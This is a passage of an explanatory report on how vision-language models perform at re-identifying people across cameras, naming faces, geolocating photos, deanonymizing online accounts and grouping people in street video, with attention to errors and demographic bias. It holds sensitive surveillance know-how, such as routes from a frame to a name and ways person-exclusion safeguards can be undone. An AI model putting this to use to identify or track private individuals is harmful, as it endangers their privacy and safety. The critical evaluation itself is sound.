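In re-ranking, a specialist model ranks the whole gallery, and the VLM then examines the top few candidates and may change their order. This keeps the number of slow comparisons small, but the VLM can't recover a match that the specialist model left off the shortlist.

Li and Gong tried this on datasets the specialist had not been trained on. They fine-tuned a small VLM (Qwen2-VL, with two billion parameters) on pairs of pictures that are hard to tell apart. They then used it to judge whether the query and each of the specialist's top 40 candidates showed the same person, and combined its confidence with the specialist's distances. The comparison includes an ordinary form of re-ranking that uses no VLM and assumes that two pictures probably show the same person if they resemble the same other pictures in the gallery.

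| Trained on, then tested on | Specialist alone | With VLM | With ordinary re-ranking | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, CUHK03 | 37.1% | 45.3% | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| Market-1501, MSMT17 | 53.4% | 59.3% | 60.9% | 63.9% |
| MSMT17, CUHK03 | 36.5% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| CUHK03, MSMT17 | 54.4% | 61.6% | 66.1% | 68.8% |

The VLM raised Rank-1 accuracy by 6 to 11 points in every transfer, but ordinary re-ranking without a VLM did at least as well. Adding the VLM to ordinary re-ranking raised accuracy by only another 3 to 6 points. This is still a real gain, because it appears in all four rows and re-ranking had already made the easy improvements. When the specialist model had been trained on images from the same cameras, there was often little room to improve. On Market-1501, the VLM raised accuracy from 94.7% to 95.1%.

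The VLM needed fine-tuning to improve matching. In a version of the test where an older neighbour method had reached 45.9%, the VLM raised the score to 51.7% with fine-tuning, but the score was 45.7% without it. A larger model, with seven billion parameters, also made no difference without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen pairs, most of which are easy, raised the score to only 46.1%.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Matching*, had a VLM write out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each of a specialist model's top five candidates. Their seven-billion-parameter VLM scored 87.7% on CUHK03 after training, up from 85.6% before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 77.6%. In one example, Gemini treated a bicycle as evidence of who was riding it, which could mislead it when people share a bicycle. The comparison leaves out the specialist model's own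 ranking, so it's unclear how much the VLM improved it or whether Gemini made it worse.

One of their training runs failed because of a problem that affects the whole task: 99.83% of randomly chosen pairs show two different people. A model trained on such pairs learned to answer no every time, which is nearly always correct but never finds a match. The model learned something useful only after the researchers picked out hard cases, as Li and Gong did.

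### After a change of clothes

Zhang and colleagues' model did poorly on PRCC, a dataset in which people change their clothes. It ranked the right person first for 46.4% of queries, slightly below the 48.1% of a specialist model from 2024. Clothing is the easiest thing to match at a distance, so a change of clothes removes most of the evidence.

The best recent result for an untrained VLM comes from this harder problem. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) used recordings of 22 people in an office from seven cameras over seven months. Two specialist models searched the gallery separately. When they disagreed about the top result, the open model Qwen3.6-27B compared the query with candidates from both shortlists and ranked the candidates.

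Using the VLM raised average Rank-1 accuracy to 64.4%, from 51.4% for the better specialist. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 9.3 to 16.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. Combining the two specialists' scores with a formula instead of a VLM gave 55.0%. The specialists agreed on 40% of the queries and were right in 75% of those. When they disagreed, the right person was in their combined shortlist 91% of the time, so the VLM could still find the correct match in most of these cases.

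This seems to contradict Li and Gong's finding that an untrained VLM adds nothing, but the models differ a good deal. Qwen3.6-27B is newer and more than ten times the size of the VLM that Li and Gong fine-tuned, and it received the candidates side by side instead of one pair at a time. The office pictures were also sharp enough to preserve faces, unlike footage from a street camera that records a face seven pixels wide.

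Even in the office, accuracy was only 46.9% in the hardest of the four scenarios, where the query and the gallery came from different days. Every person sought was in the gallery, so the test did not cover open-set search. The method also needs a gallery with identity labels, which raw street footage lacks, to check whether the two specialists' top results show the same person.

The VLM's judgements were not very stable. When Dominguez-Dager and colleagues swapped the order of the two shortlists, the VLM's first choice changed in 18% to 31% of the cases it judged. The changes mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by about two points at most. This instability matters less for a benchmark than for an individual, whom the system might pick out only because of the shortlist order.

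Rank-1 accuracy rose when the VLM had up to 16 candidates instead of six, then levelled off with longer shortlists. In the hardest scenario, with 40 candidates from a single specialist, 32% of the VLM's answers needed correcting because they were not valid orderings of the list, compared with 0.2% or fewer for lists of up to ten. A VLM with this error rate on 40 pictures is far from able to search a city by itself. The VLM also accounted for more than 99% of the system's computation, although the specialists had searched the whole gallery.

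Some of the errors involved apparent gender. In one case the VLM inferred from long hair that the person was a woman and moved three correct pictures from near the top of the list to near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues present a case where the same kind of reasoning succeeded. Their model correctly rejected a lookalike in similar clothes because it classified one person as female and the other as male. Apparent gender is often a useful cue, but the errors it causes will tend to affect the same people each time.

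### Matching that nobody asked for

A system can learn to match people even if its developers did not intend it to. In *Emergent AI Surveillance*, Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025) studied instance search, in which an investigator supplies a picture of a particular object, such as a car or a bag, and the software finds it elsewhere in the footage. They trained embedding models on about 93,000 pictures of objects from YouTube videos, with every person removed, and then tested the models on people.

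A CLIP model trained this way reached a mean average precision of 33.8% on CUHK03. Leaving people in the training data raised that only to 34.7%. However, CLIP had already seen people in the 400 million captioned web pictures it first learned from. It scored 22.9% before the object training, which added about 11 points.

The stricter experiment trained the same network from scratch on things like cars and animals, with no images of people. It still reached 19.6% on CUHK03 and 78.4% on the people in the YouTube videos. These scores are poor beside a specialist's (Li and Gong's got 69.0% when trained on CUHK03).

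A model that can tell one bag from another can probably also tell one dressed person from another, because both tasks rely on colour, pattern and shape. When Nguyen and colleagues cropped the pictures to show only the upper clothing, the CLIP model still scored 25.6%, and it scored 18.5% with bags alone. Police who buy software to trace stolen cars may therefore also be able to use it to follow people.

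Nguyen and colleagues tested two safeguards. One runs a detector over the footage and leaves anything it labels as a person out of the searchable index. The other, which they call confusion loss, adds a penalty during training whenever two pictures of people have similar embeddings, so the model learns to give pictures of the same person dissimilar embeddings. The table gives mean average precision.

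| Safeguard | People, YouTube | Objects, YouTube | People, CUHK03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 89.9% | 33.8% |
| People left out of the index | 4.4% | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| Confusion loss | 10.6% | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Both | 1.7% | 82.0% | 0.2% |

Leaving people out of the index is the better trade-off, since it removes nearly all the matching and lowers accuracy on objects by one point. Using both safeguards lowered accuracy by 8 points on the YouTube objects and by 12 on a second video dataset with more overlapping objects. However, anyone the detector labels as something else stays searchable, and if it makes that mistake more often for some groups of people, they get less protection. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether it does. An operator who controls the index could also put people back in.

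Confusion loss is harder to undo because it's part of the model, but it works best on whole figures. Matching on CUHK03 rose from 0.6% to 3.0% when the pictures showed only upper clothing, to 4.1% with bags, and to 6.1% with a crop from the middle of the body. These scores are still low, but better tools for cutting out bags and clothes might raise them. The method also requires training pictures of people, which a developer avoiding personal data would have left out.

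## Can they put a name to a stranger?

Video of the courier contains no name unless a badge is readable, so a system has to find the name elsewhere. It can compare the courier's face with named photographs. A VLM may also have learned to link the face to a name from captioned pictures in its training data, or it may reason from clues such as a logo, a uniform or a street sign and look up the rest with a search tool.

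| Route to a name | What it needs | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing faces | A clear view of the face and a gallery of named photographs | Anyone in the gallery |
| Recall from training data | Enough captioned pictures of the person in that data | Mostly public figures |
| Reasoning from context | Readable clues, and usually a search tool | People whose visible details match something on record |

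For a private individual, comparing faces is usually the most direct route. It is also a job that specialist models already do very well.

### Comparing two faces

Face verification means deciding whether two pictures show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open VLMs on this task, using six standard test sets of 6,000 pairs each. Half of the pairs show the same person, so guessing scores 50%. The table compares the best VLM overall, Qwen2-VL-7B, with a specialist face recognition model.

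| Test set | Pictures in each pair | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary photographs from the web | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| CFP-FF | Both faces from the front | 93.1% | 99.99% |
| CFP-FP | One from the front, one in profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| CPLFW | Heads at different angles | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| CALFW | Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| AgeDB-30 | Ages 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
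| Average | | 81.1% | 97.3% |

The VLM made about 40 times as many mistakes as the specialist on LFW. It was wrong a third of the time on AgeDB-30, which would matter if the only named photograph of somebody were old. Thirteen of the 27 VLMs averaged under 54%, barely better than guessing. Even a specialist trained on computer-generated faces averaged 92.8%, well ahead of every VLM. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.6% with seven billion parameters and 70.3% with 32 billion.

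The datasets' licences kept commercial models out of this test, and the cropped pictures may have put the VLMs at a disadvantage. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, found that general-purpose image models do better when the picture shows more than the face. At a false match rate of 0.01%, one version of CLIP found 65% of the true matches on LFW from tight crops and 82% from pictures that included hair, shoulders and background. AdaFace, a specialist face-recognition model, fell from 99% to 77%. Hair and background help to match web photographs, but they may have changed by the time somebody walks past a camera.

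Newer VLMs are much better. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 200,000 pairs of face photos from LFW in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*. Gemma 4 31B had an equal error rate of 1.3%, compared with 5.6% for the best of three specialist models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts different people as often as it wrongly rejects the same person.

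The specialists' result is odd, which makes the VLM's apparent win less certain. AdaFace missed 6.05% of true pairs at a false match rate of 0.1% and 6.13% at 0.01%. Allowing only a tenth as many false matches should normally increase the misses by more than that. A likely explanation is that the face-cropping software picked the wrong person in some of the pictures, which no threshold can fix. Sony and colleagues found that AdaFace missed under 1% of true pairs on LFW at the stricter setting.

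The stricter setting matters most for finding a stranger. In a gallery of a million named faces, one search at a false match rate of 1.3% would produce about 13,000 wrong matches. At 0.01% it would produce about 100, but Gemma then missed 21% of the true pairs. This is partly because VLMs tend to give similarity scores in steps of 0.05, which leaves few possible thresholds. For comparison, Sony and colleagues cite NIST's evaluations, in which the leading specialist missed 0.07% of true matches on visa photographs at a false match rate of 0.01%. On pictures from border kiosks, where people don't pose carefully, the best system missed 3.4% at a false match rate of 0.001%.

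All of these pictures are far better than what camera A records across the square, where a face is about seven pixels wide. AdaFace works on crops 112 pixels across. For a face to fill one, an image 1,920 pixels wide would have to cover only about 2.6 metres, roughly the width of a shop entrance. Specialists can work with less, but a camera in a doorway is still much more useful for naming people than one overlooking a square.

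### Whose faces the models get wrong

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine open VLMs with two to eight billion parameters, but dropped one because it only ever gave two different scores. The first test set, IJB-C, has many photographs and video frames of each person, and the study used a sample of 10,000 comparisons from it. The second, RFW, has 24,000 comparisons divided equally among four ethnic groups. The table shows equal error rates for the five best models on IJB-C. FaceLLM-8B is the only one with extra training on faces.

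| Model | IJB-C, everyone | IJB-C, women | IJB-C, men | RFW, everyone | RFW, African | RFW, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 29.5% | 35.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 34.4% | 39.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 35.0% | 40.9% | 26.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 35.1% | 42.0% | 29.0% |
| Valley2 | 16.2% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 39.7% | 45.9% | 30.3% |

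Öztürk and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two sets to the number of pictures per person. The median person has nine pictures in an IJB-C comparison and three in an RFW one. The VLM compares every picture of one person with every picture of the other, and the system averages the scores, of which there are 81 with nine pictures each and nine with three. If the errors were random and independent, averaging N scores would divide their spread by √N, cutting it to a ninth with 81 scores and a third with nine. The real benefit is smaller because each picture is used in several comparisons, so a bad one spoils several scores.

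This probably explains only part of the difference. When Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel gave Qwen2-VL-7B single pairs from RFW, it was wrong 32% of the time, about the same as here. Three pictures per person apparently didn't help it much, and RFW may be harder.

The courier's half-minute ride would provide plenty of frames to average, but many would share the same light, angle and blur, and averaging doesn't remove an error that occurs in every frame. The comparisons are also slow. The IJB-C sample took about 20 days per model on one high-end graphics card, or roughly 500 comparisons a day. At that speed, checking one person against a million others would take more than five years.

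The differences by ethnicity don't follow one pattern. On IJB-C, white people had the highest error rate in five of the eight models, whereas older face recognition systems have often done worst on darker-skinned people. On RFW, the African group had the highest error rate in all eight. Öztürk and colleagues also tested using the same threshold for everyone, as most real systems would. With FaceLLM-8B's threshold set at its overall equal error rate on RFW, the false match rate (how often the model takes two different people for the same person) was nearly five times as high for the worst-affected group as for the least affected. Their figures imply rates of about 61% and 13%.

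Gender made less difference. Women had the higher error rate in seven of the eight models, by between 0.1 and 3.8 percentage points. A small gap can also come from poor accuracy across all groups. Ovis1.5 had one of the smallest ethnic gaps on RFW because it was close to guessing for everybody.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, showed yet another pattern. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) found that it verified faces correctly 90.0% of the time overall. It scored 94.5% for Black women and for white men, but 80.1% for Asian women. With 120 samples per group, each group's figure could be off by several points, but the 14-point gap is probably real. Two of the three open models in the same test did worst on Indian women. A buyer therefore can't assume that a VLM has the same weak spots as earlier face recognition systems or other VLMs.

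### Remembering a famous face

A VLM can sometimes name a person without any gallery, because its training data included pictures of them captioned with their name. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) showed that CLIP had learned to link faces to names. They gave the model several pictures of one person and a long list of possible names. If CLIP kept picking the right name, the person had very probably been in its training data.

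Results for models that answer in words are patchy. In *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025), LLaVA-NeXT named five of nine Western celebrities and none of the Asian ones. GPT-4o described the people's appearance but named nobody. That may reflect OpenAI's rules rather than an inability to recognise them, and counting only correct names doesn't distinguish the two. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5-14B recognised only two of the celebrities tried. *HumanVideo-MME* (2025) found a similar weakness in video. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored about 95% or more on multiple-choice questions about people's intentions, but only 43% and 50% on questions about who they were.

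The problem is usually recognition rather than a lack of facts. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested models that reason before answering on questions that require them to recognise what a picture shows and then recall a fact about it. When the question named the subject, the models correctly answered 84.9% of the questions they had previously failed. The test covers more than people, but a model might similarly know a local politician's voting record and still not recognise the politician's face at the protest.

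Fame makes a person easier for a model to name. *NAMESAKES* (2026) tested text-to-image models on 1,269 names from Wikipedia and compared how well they had memorised each person's face with that person's page views. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.53, which suggests that fame accounts for roughly 13% to 28% of the variation (the correlation squared), so models fail to memorise some well-known people but do memorise some obscure ones. VLMs may differ in detail, but they also learn faces from captioned pictures, and most people on the square will have few captioned pictures online.

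A correct name doesn't prove that the model recognised a face. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested models on famous pictures from which the celebrity had been removed, and some still named the missing person because they had memorised the picture. This makes celebrity tests a poor guide to street video, which contains no famous pictures.

A VLM can also learn to recognise private people if somebody deliberately trains it on them. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a VLM on one person's private photographs, along with text that reveals who they are. Anyone who later shows the model a new picture of that person can get their name, and possibly details of their property and relationships. This amounts to storing a gallery inside the model, so the attacker still needs named photographs of the victim, and an ordinary face search system could use the same photographs with less effort.

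### Working from clues

A VLM can also ignore the face and reason from everything else. The best-tested version of this skill is working out where somebody took a photograph. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) built DoxBench, a test set of 500 photographs they took in California, including staged selfies and pictures of homes, and asked 13 models for the locations.

GPT-5 located 17.4% of the photographs to within 564 metres, the threshold for a precise location under California law. People without special training did so for 6.0%. GPT-5's median error was 4.35 kilometres, compared with 37 kilometres for the people, but its figure leaves out the 22% of photographs for which it gave no usable address. The models relied on clues such as building styles, plants, street signs and rubbish bins. Search tools help further: *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent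 Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) cites a median error of 1.09 kilometres for OpenAI's o3 with web search and image zooming, on pictures of people at private homes.

DoxBench measures how well a model finds a place, not whether it can name a person. A selfie taken at home is risky because the address may narrow the search to one household. But whoever runs a street camera already knows its location, so the more useful clues are things people wear or carry, such as a company logo, a school uniform or a conference lanyard.

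With enough such clues, language models can identify many people from text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed from the accounts. Its system found 55.0% of the people at 90% precision, while an older method that used structured data such as job titles and cities found 0.1%. At 99% precision, the language models still found 45.1%.

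At 90% precision, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and still found 55% among 89,000. However, everyone it looked for had an account in the pool and had publicly linked their two profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

In another test, an agent with web access had to find the real person behind a Hacker News account. It identified 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 each. A skilled investigator could have used the same evidence, but would have needed hours.

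None of this is enough to name a passer-by, because the system works from text. A Hacker News user may have written hundreds of comments about jobs, cities and hobbies, but camera A shows only the courier's green box and jacket, which might fit several thousand couriers. The study does cite an older finding that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone data. A city that matched the courier across four cameras would have four such points, but it would still need phone records, or something like them, to link those points to a name.

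*MultiPriv* (2025) tests how well VLMs connect scattered information about one person, using invented profiles with faces, names and private details. It reports that 60% of widely used VLMs could do this reasoning, with accuracy of up to 80%. The profiles supply the connections that a real investigator would have to find, so the result is more relevant to what happens once a name is known. No study described here tested the whole process, from a frame of street video through open-ended search to a verified name.

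### What a VLM adds to a face search engine

A face search engine ranks a large gallery of faces by their similarity to a new picture. It doesn't need a VLM if the courier is in the gallery and the picture is good, and comparing faces more carefully with a VLM won't find a courier who isn't in the gallery. A VLM could still help by combining its output with the engine's, checking the shortlist, or reading the material that comes with the results.

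Sony and colleagues combined a specialist's scores with those from the image encoder of BLIP-2, an older VLM. This raised the share of true matches AdaFace found on IJB-C from 73.2% to 85.8%, at a false match rate of 0.0001%, or about one wrong match in a million comparisons. But ArcFace, another specialist, reached 83.1% alone, and the best combination reached 85.9%, so a city that already had ArcFace would gain less than three points. On IJB-S, a third face set, the gain over the better specialist was 0.2 points, and adding CLIP to AdaFace lowered its result by 21 points.

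For checking shortlists, the researchers gave GPT-4o 200 pairs from LFW, half of which AdaFace had got wrong. GPT-4o judged all 200 correctly when it saw only the pictures. When it also saw a similarity score from a face recognition model, it got 150 right, and when it was told AdaFace's verdict as well, 116. All the new mistakes were on pairs that AdaFace had got wrong. Of the 50 pairs that AdaFace had wrongly matched, GPT-4o rejected all 50 without a hint, 12 with the score and 6 with the verdict. A VLM that sees the search engine's answer first is therefore a very poor check on it. (The perfect score without hints may also flatter GPT-4o, since it could have seen these public photographs in training.)

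Results were less impressive on harder pictures. On 4,000 pairs from IJB-S, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time, Grok-4 59% and AdaFace 42%. The researchers had picked pairs that were difficult for AdaFace, which scored below the 50% expected from guessing. On a wider sample of 24,489 pairs, combining the VLMs' scores with AdaFace's did not improve accuracy. As with re-ranking whole figures, the VLM may be worth using only for a few doubtful cases.

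Estrada-Real and colleagues (2026) combined VLMs with one another instead of with a specialist model. Two models scored each pair and explained their scores, and a third made the decision. The best combination lowered the equal error rate from Gemma's 1.30% to 1.06%. But at a false match rate of 0.01%, it missed 30.5% of true pairs, while Gemma alone missed 21.4%. For searching a large gallery, the combination was worse than its best member.

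The explanations may help most with crowded pictures. In one example, Gemma detected that the other two models had compared the wrong men and overruled them. A face search engine returns only a number, which wouldn't reveal that mistake. In another example, however, the deciding model overruled the other two because it had compared two people in the same photograph with each other.

Explanations can also make a wrong match more convincing. Gemma gave two different people a similarity of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. That may have been an accurate description of two people who look alike. Estrada-Real and colleagues also cite research in which VLMs became more accurate when they received a specialist's scores, but justified their answers with facial details that nobody could verify or that weren't there. An officer who reads a fluent description of matching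 cheekbones may trust the match more than if they had seen only a score, although the description adds no independent evidence.

Language models may be most useful after the face search. An engine that searches the web returns pictures and the pages they came from, and somebody has to read those pages to work out which name belongs to which face. Language models are good at that kind of reading, as the Hacker News results show, and they do it for a few dollars. They could also reject a match if the candidate lives on another continent or died in 2019. A wrong match that passes this check would attach another real person's name, employer and home town to the stranger.

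## Can they tell which people belong together?

Once the police have one protester's name, they may want to know who that person was with. In *EgoGroups* (2026), Murrugarra-Llerena, Chitale and colleagues define a social group as two or more people engaged with each other in an interaction or activity. Examples include a family shopping together or a customer and a shopkeeper exchanging goods. Strangers at a bus stop, commuters walking the same way and a concert audience as a whole don't count. By this definition, the courier and someone signing for a parcel form a group for half a minute. The nine protesters on the square could be one group or four, depending on who is talking to whom.

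Researchers treat three tasks separately: grouping the people in a single frame, following a group as its members join, leave or move to another camera's view, and clustering people across a whole collection of footage. Clustering may use a trait described in words, such as carrying a placard, or which people repeatedly appear together. Most of the evidence on VLMs concerns single frames.

### Building groups from pairs

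*MINGLE* (Liu, Schild and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for urban planners who want to know where in a city people gather. In still street-view pictures, a detector first draws a box round each person. Another model estimates how far away each part of the picture is, because two people who look side by side may be twenty metres apart.

A VLM then judges whether people belong to the same group, two at a time. For each pair, the software crops the picture to the area containing both people and marks them with boxes. The VLM receives this crop, the same crop of the depth map and a depth value for each person, and answers yes, no or not sure. Twenty people make 190 pairs, so the software can skip pairs of people who are too far apart. In the researchers' test, this removed only 3 of 1,071 pairs.

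The last step merges pairs into groups. Each person starts as a separate cluster, and the software keeps joining clusters as long as this brings more "yes" pairs together. It then draws one box round each group.

General-purpose VLMs were poor at judging whether two people belonged together, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. People labelled 79,265 pairs for the project, marking 4,520 of them "not sure". On 2,000 test pairs, the best fine-tuned version found 79% of the pairs that belonged together, and 65% of the pairs it grouped were correct. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 58% and 50%. Claude Sonnet found 16% of the pairs that belonged together, and GPT-4o found none. The best version was trained without the "not sure" examples, so it was unlikely to abstain.

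Half the pairs in the test belonged together, but on a street far fewer do. Among ten couples, for example, only 10 of the 190 possible pairs belong together. The fine-tuned model wrongly answered yes to about 37% of the "no" pairs in the test. With the same error rates, it would produce about 8 correct links and 67 false ones on this street. The real result should be better, because many of the test pairs probably came from pictures that the researchers had selected for looking like groups. Still, 65% is an optimistic figure for an ordinary street.

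For whole groups, the main score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are. All F1 scores below are out of 100. MINGLE scored 60, with 75% precision and 61% recall. (Those figures would give an F1 of 67, so the researchers may have averaged the score over separate pictures.) A group counted as found if the overlap between the predicted box and the labelled box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. This measures where a group is, which is what a planner needs, but it doesn't check who is in the group, since a passer-by walking behind two friends is also inside their box.

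GPT-4o, Claude and three other general VLMs scored between 0 and 2 on the same test. But they had to produce the box coordinates themselves, and VLMs of that generation were bad at this. Qwen2-VL scored 0 on this test but 53 on recognising pairs that belonged together, so the near-zero results are weak evidence about social judgement.

Liu and colleagues also released a dataset of 100,000 street-view images, with boxes marking 588,430 people and 72,537 groups. The images come from Apple, Google, Microsoft's Bing and Mapillary. People made some of the labels and MINGLE made the others, so a model trained on the dataset may learn some of MINGLE's mistakes, and a test that used those labels would count those mistakes as correct. A city would need to install little, because mapping companies have already taken such images for other reasons. New York alone has more than eight million street views.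 The researchers list surveillance among the potentially harmful uses.

### How one wrong link merges two groups

Suppose the family of four passes five protesters who are heading home at camera B. Nine people make 36 pairs: 6 within the family, 10 among the protesters and 20 between the two groups. The VLM gets 35 of them right, or 97%. Its only mistake is to link the father with a protester who stepped aside to let him pass. If the software groups everyone who is linked, directly or through others, that mistake puts all nine people in one group and creates 20 false associations, including one between each child and each protester.

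A missed link does less damage than a false one. If the VLM answers no for the father and one child, the mother still connects them. This way of merging will therefore produce large false groups if the VLM answers yes too often, but may lose very little if it answers no slightly too often. The risk of a false merge also grows with the number of people nearby. If each of the 20 pairs between the groups has an independent 5% chance of a wrong yes, the chance of at least one wrong yes is 64%.

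As Liu and colleagues describe it, MINGLE's merging rule doesn't clearly protect against wrongly merging two groups. A yes between two people in a group raises the group's score, but a no apparently doesn't lower it, so a single wrong yes would be enough to merge two groups. Subtracting a point for every no would keep the family and the protesters apart, since merging them would gain one point and lose 19. But it would also break up real groups. If four friends were walking in a row and the VLM linked only those next to each other, the software could form two pairs and then keep them separate, because joining them would gain one point and lose three.

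The usual scoring method can hide the error of merging two groups. It counts a detected group as correct if the people it shares with a real group make up more than half of the larger of the two. When a model merges five protesters with a family of four, the merged group shares five of its nine members (56%) with the protesters, so the protesters count as found. It shares four of nine (44%) with the family, so the family counts as missed. Precision is 100%, recall is 50%, and F1 is a respectable 67%, although an officer reading the output would see nine protesters, including children.

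### Why crowds are so much harder

Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues used this scoring method on 540 five-second clips from walking-tour videos, filmed in 128 cities in 65 countries. A third of the clips show sparse scenes, a third moderately busy ones and a third crowds. Human annotators marked 5,151 groups. Each VLM received one frame with the people already marked, and a list of their estimated 3D positions. A text-only version of each model received only the list. The table gives F1 scores that exclude people who were alone.

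| Model | Sparse | Moderate | Crowded | All scenes | All scenes, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.2 | 37.6 | 24.1 | 32.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 58.5 | 33.1 | 21.6 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 56.1 | 26.6 | 14.0 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 55.7 | 27.7 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 50.2 | 33.3 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 31.4 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8B | 50.1 | 19.9 | 7.3 | 17.6 | 15.9 |

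Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 32.4. In crowds it scored 24.1. It found about a quarter of the real groups there, and more than three quarters of the groups it reported were wrong. (The paper's discussion gives 32.4 as the crowd score, but its detailed results show it is the score for all scenes.) Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's newest model, so current scores may be higher. Size alone doesn't seem to determine the score, since a Qwen model with three billion parameters nearly tied with Gemini overall and beat it in crowds.

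Regional results use a different measure, average precision, which also counts whether a model recognises people who are alone. Most models scored lower on scenes from Africa and the Middle East. Gemini, for example, scored 62.4 in Africa and 60.2 in the Middle East, compared with 71.8 in Nordic Europe. Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues suspect that Western scenes are better represented in the training data. Gemini's results fit that idea, because adding the picture raised its score by 9 points in Nordic Europe and by less than one in the Middle East. But the text-only version of Qwen3, which had no images, scored 57.7 in the Middle East and 67.7 in Nordic Europe, so part of the gap may come from how closely people stand or how crowded the clips are. Some of it may also be chance, since there are about 50 clips per region on average.

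On JRDB, an older benchmark filmed by a mobile robot, Gemini scored 44.6 and the best trained system scored 41.2. No other VLM came close to either. Gemini found more of the groups than the trained system (46% against 31%), but with lower precision (43% against 61%). Somebody counting groups in a park might prefer Gemini, but the trained system's mistakes are less harmful for deciding whom to question about a protest.

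### How much of this is geometry?

These tests were easier than real use in one way, because the researchers supplied the boxes around the people. A real system has to find everyone first, and it can't group a child it fails to detect behind a pushchair. The models were also at a disadvantage, because they were given a single frame while the annotators could replay the clip. A father and a child who has run ahead look like strangers in one picture but may be easy to connect over five seconds.

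With text only and no picture, Gemini lost just three points overall, and its JRDB score of 42.4 was still ahead of the trained system. Two of the Qwen models did better without the picture. Much of the measured skill may therefore come from geometry, because people who stand close together often belong together, and a model can work that out from coordinates.

Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues encouraged this by telling the models to compare the distances between people and group those who were close together, even though their definition of a group excludes people who merely share a space. The results therefore can't show how well the models interpret gestures, glances or matching football scarves, because the models weren't told to look for them.

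Pictures contain useful evidence beyond people's positions. *Dynamic Group Detection using VLM-augmented Temporal Groupness Graph* (2025), by Yokoyama, Nakatani and Ukita, describes the trained system that scored 41.2 above. It combines people's movements and face directions with features from a fine-tuned version of CLIP. On JRDB, removing the picture features lowered its F1 from 79.0 to 69.7, and removing the movement features lowered it to 68.7. Pictures also show roughly where people are, so this comparison doesn't completely separate appearance from position.

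The same system scored 79.0 in its developers' test and 41.2 in EgoGroups, on the same benchmark. The scores probably differ because Yokoyama and colleagues count a person who is alone as a group of one, while Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues leave such people out. Recognising that somebody is alone is usually easier than finding all the members of a family. A buyer who reads "79% F1" in a brochure needs to know whether the seller counted people who are alone.

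### Following a group over time

Groups can change during a video, as when three friends split up at a corner or a protester walks over to talk to a bystander. Yokoyama and colleagues designed their system to handle such changes. It circles two people in a frame and estimates the probability that they are together, then repeats this for other pairs and frames. It also links each person to themselves in the next frame and divides the resulting network into clusters, with many strong links within each cluster and few between clusters. A person can therefore belong to one group at the start of the video and another at the end.

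On JRDB, the system scored 76.9 at tracking changing groups, with people who were alone included. Training CLIP to recognise when something is blocking the view of a person helped, because the system can then rely more on movement. Without that training, the score was 68.6. The clustering also helps to bridge short gaps, such as when one friend walks behind another.

The tests with hand-drawn boxes and with boxes from an ordinary tracker may not be directly comparable. A rival method scored 50.2 with hand-drawn boxes but 66.7 with the tracker's, even though the tracker's are less accurate, perhaps because people the tracker missed were left out of the scoring. The score of 77.4 with the tracker's boxes therefore may not show that hand-drawn boxes matter little.

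The system's mistakes came mostly from relying too much on movement. It merged strangers who stayed near each other for a long time, and it left out one member of a group of three who took a different path from the other two. It would likely make the same mistakes with strangers in a bus queue or a child who runs ahead of their family. Each recording lasted less than a minute.

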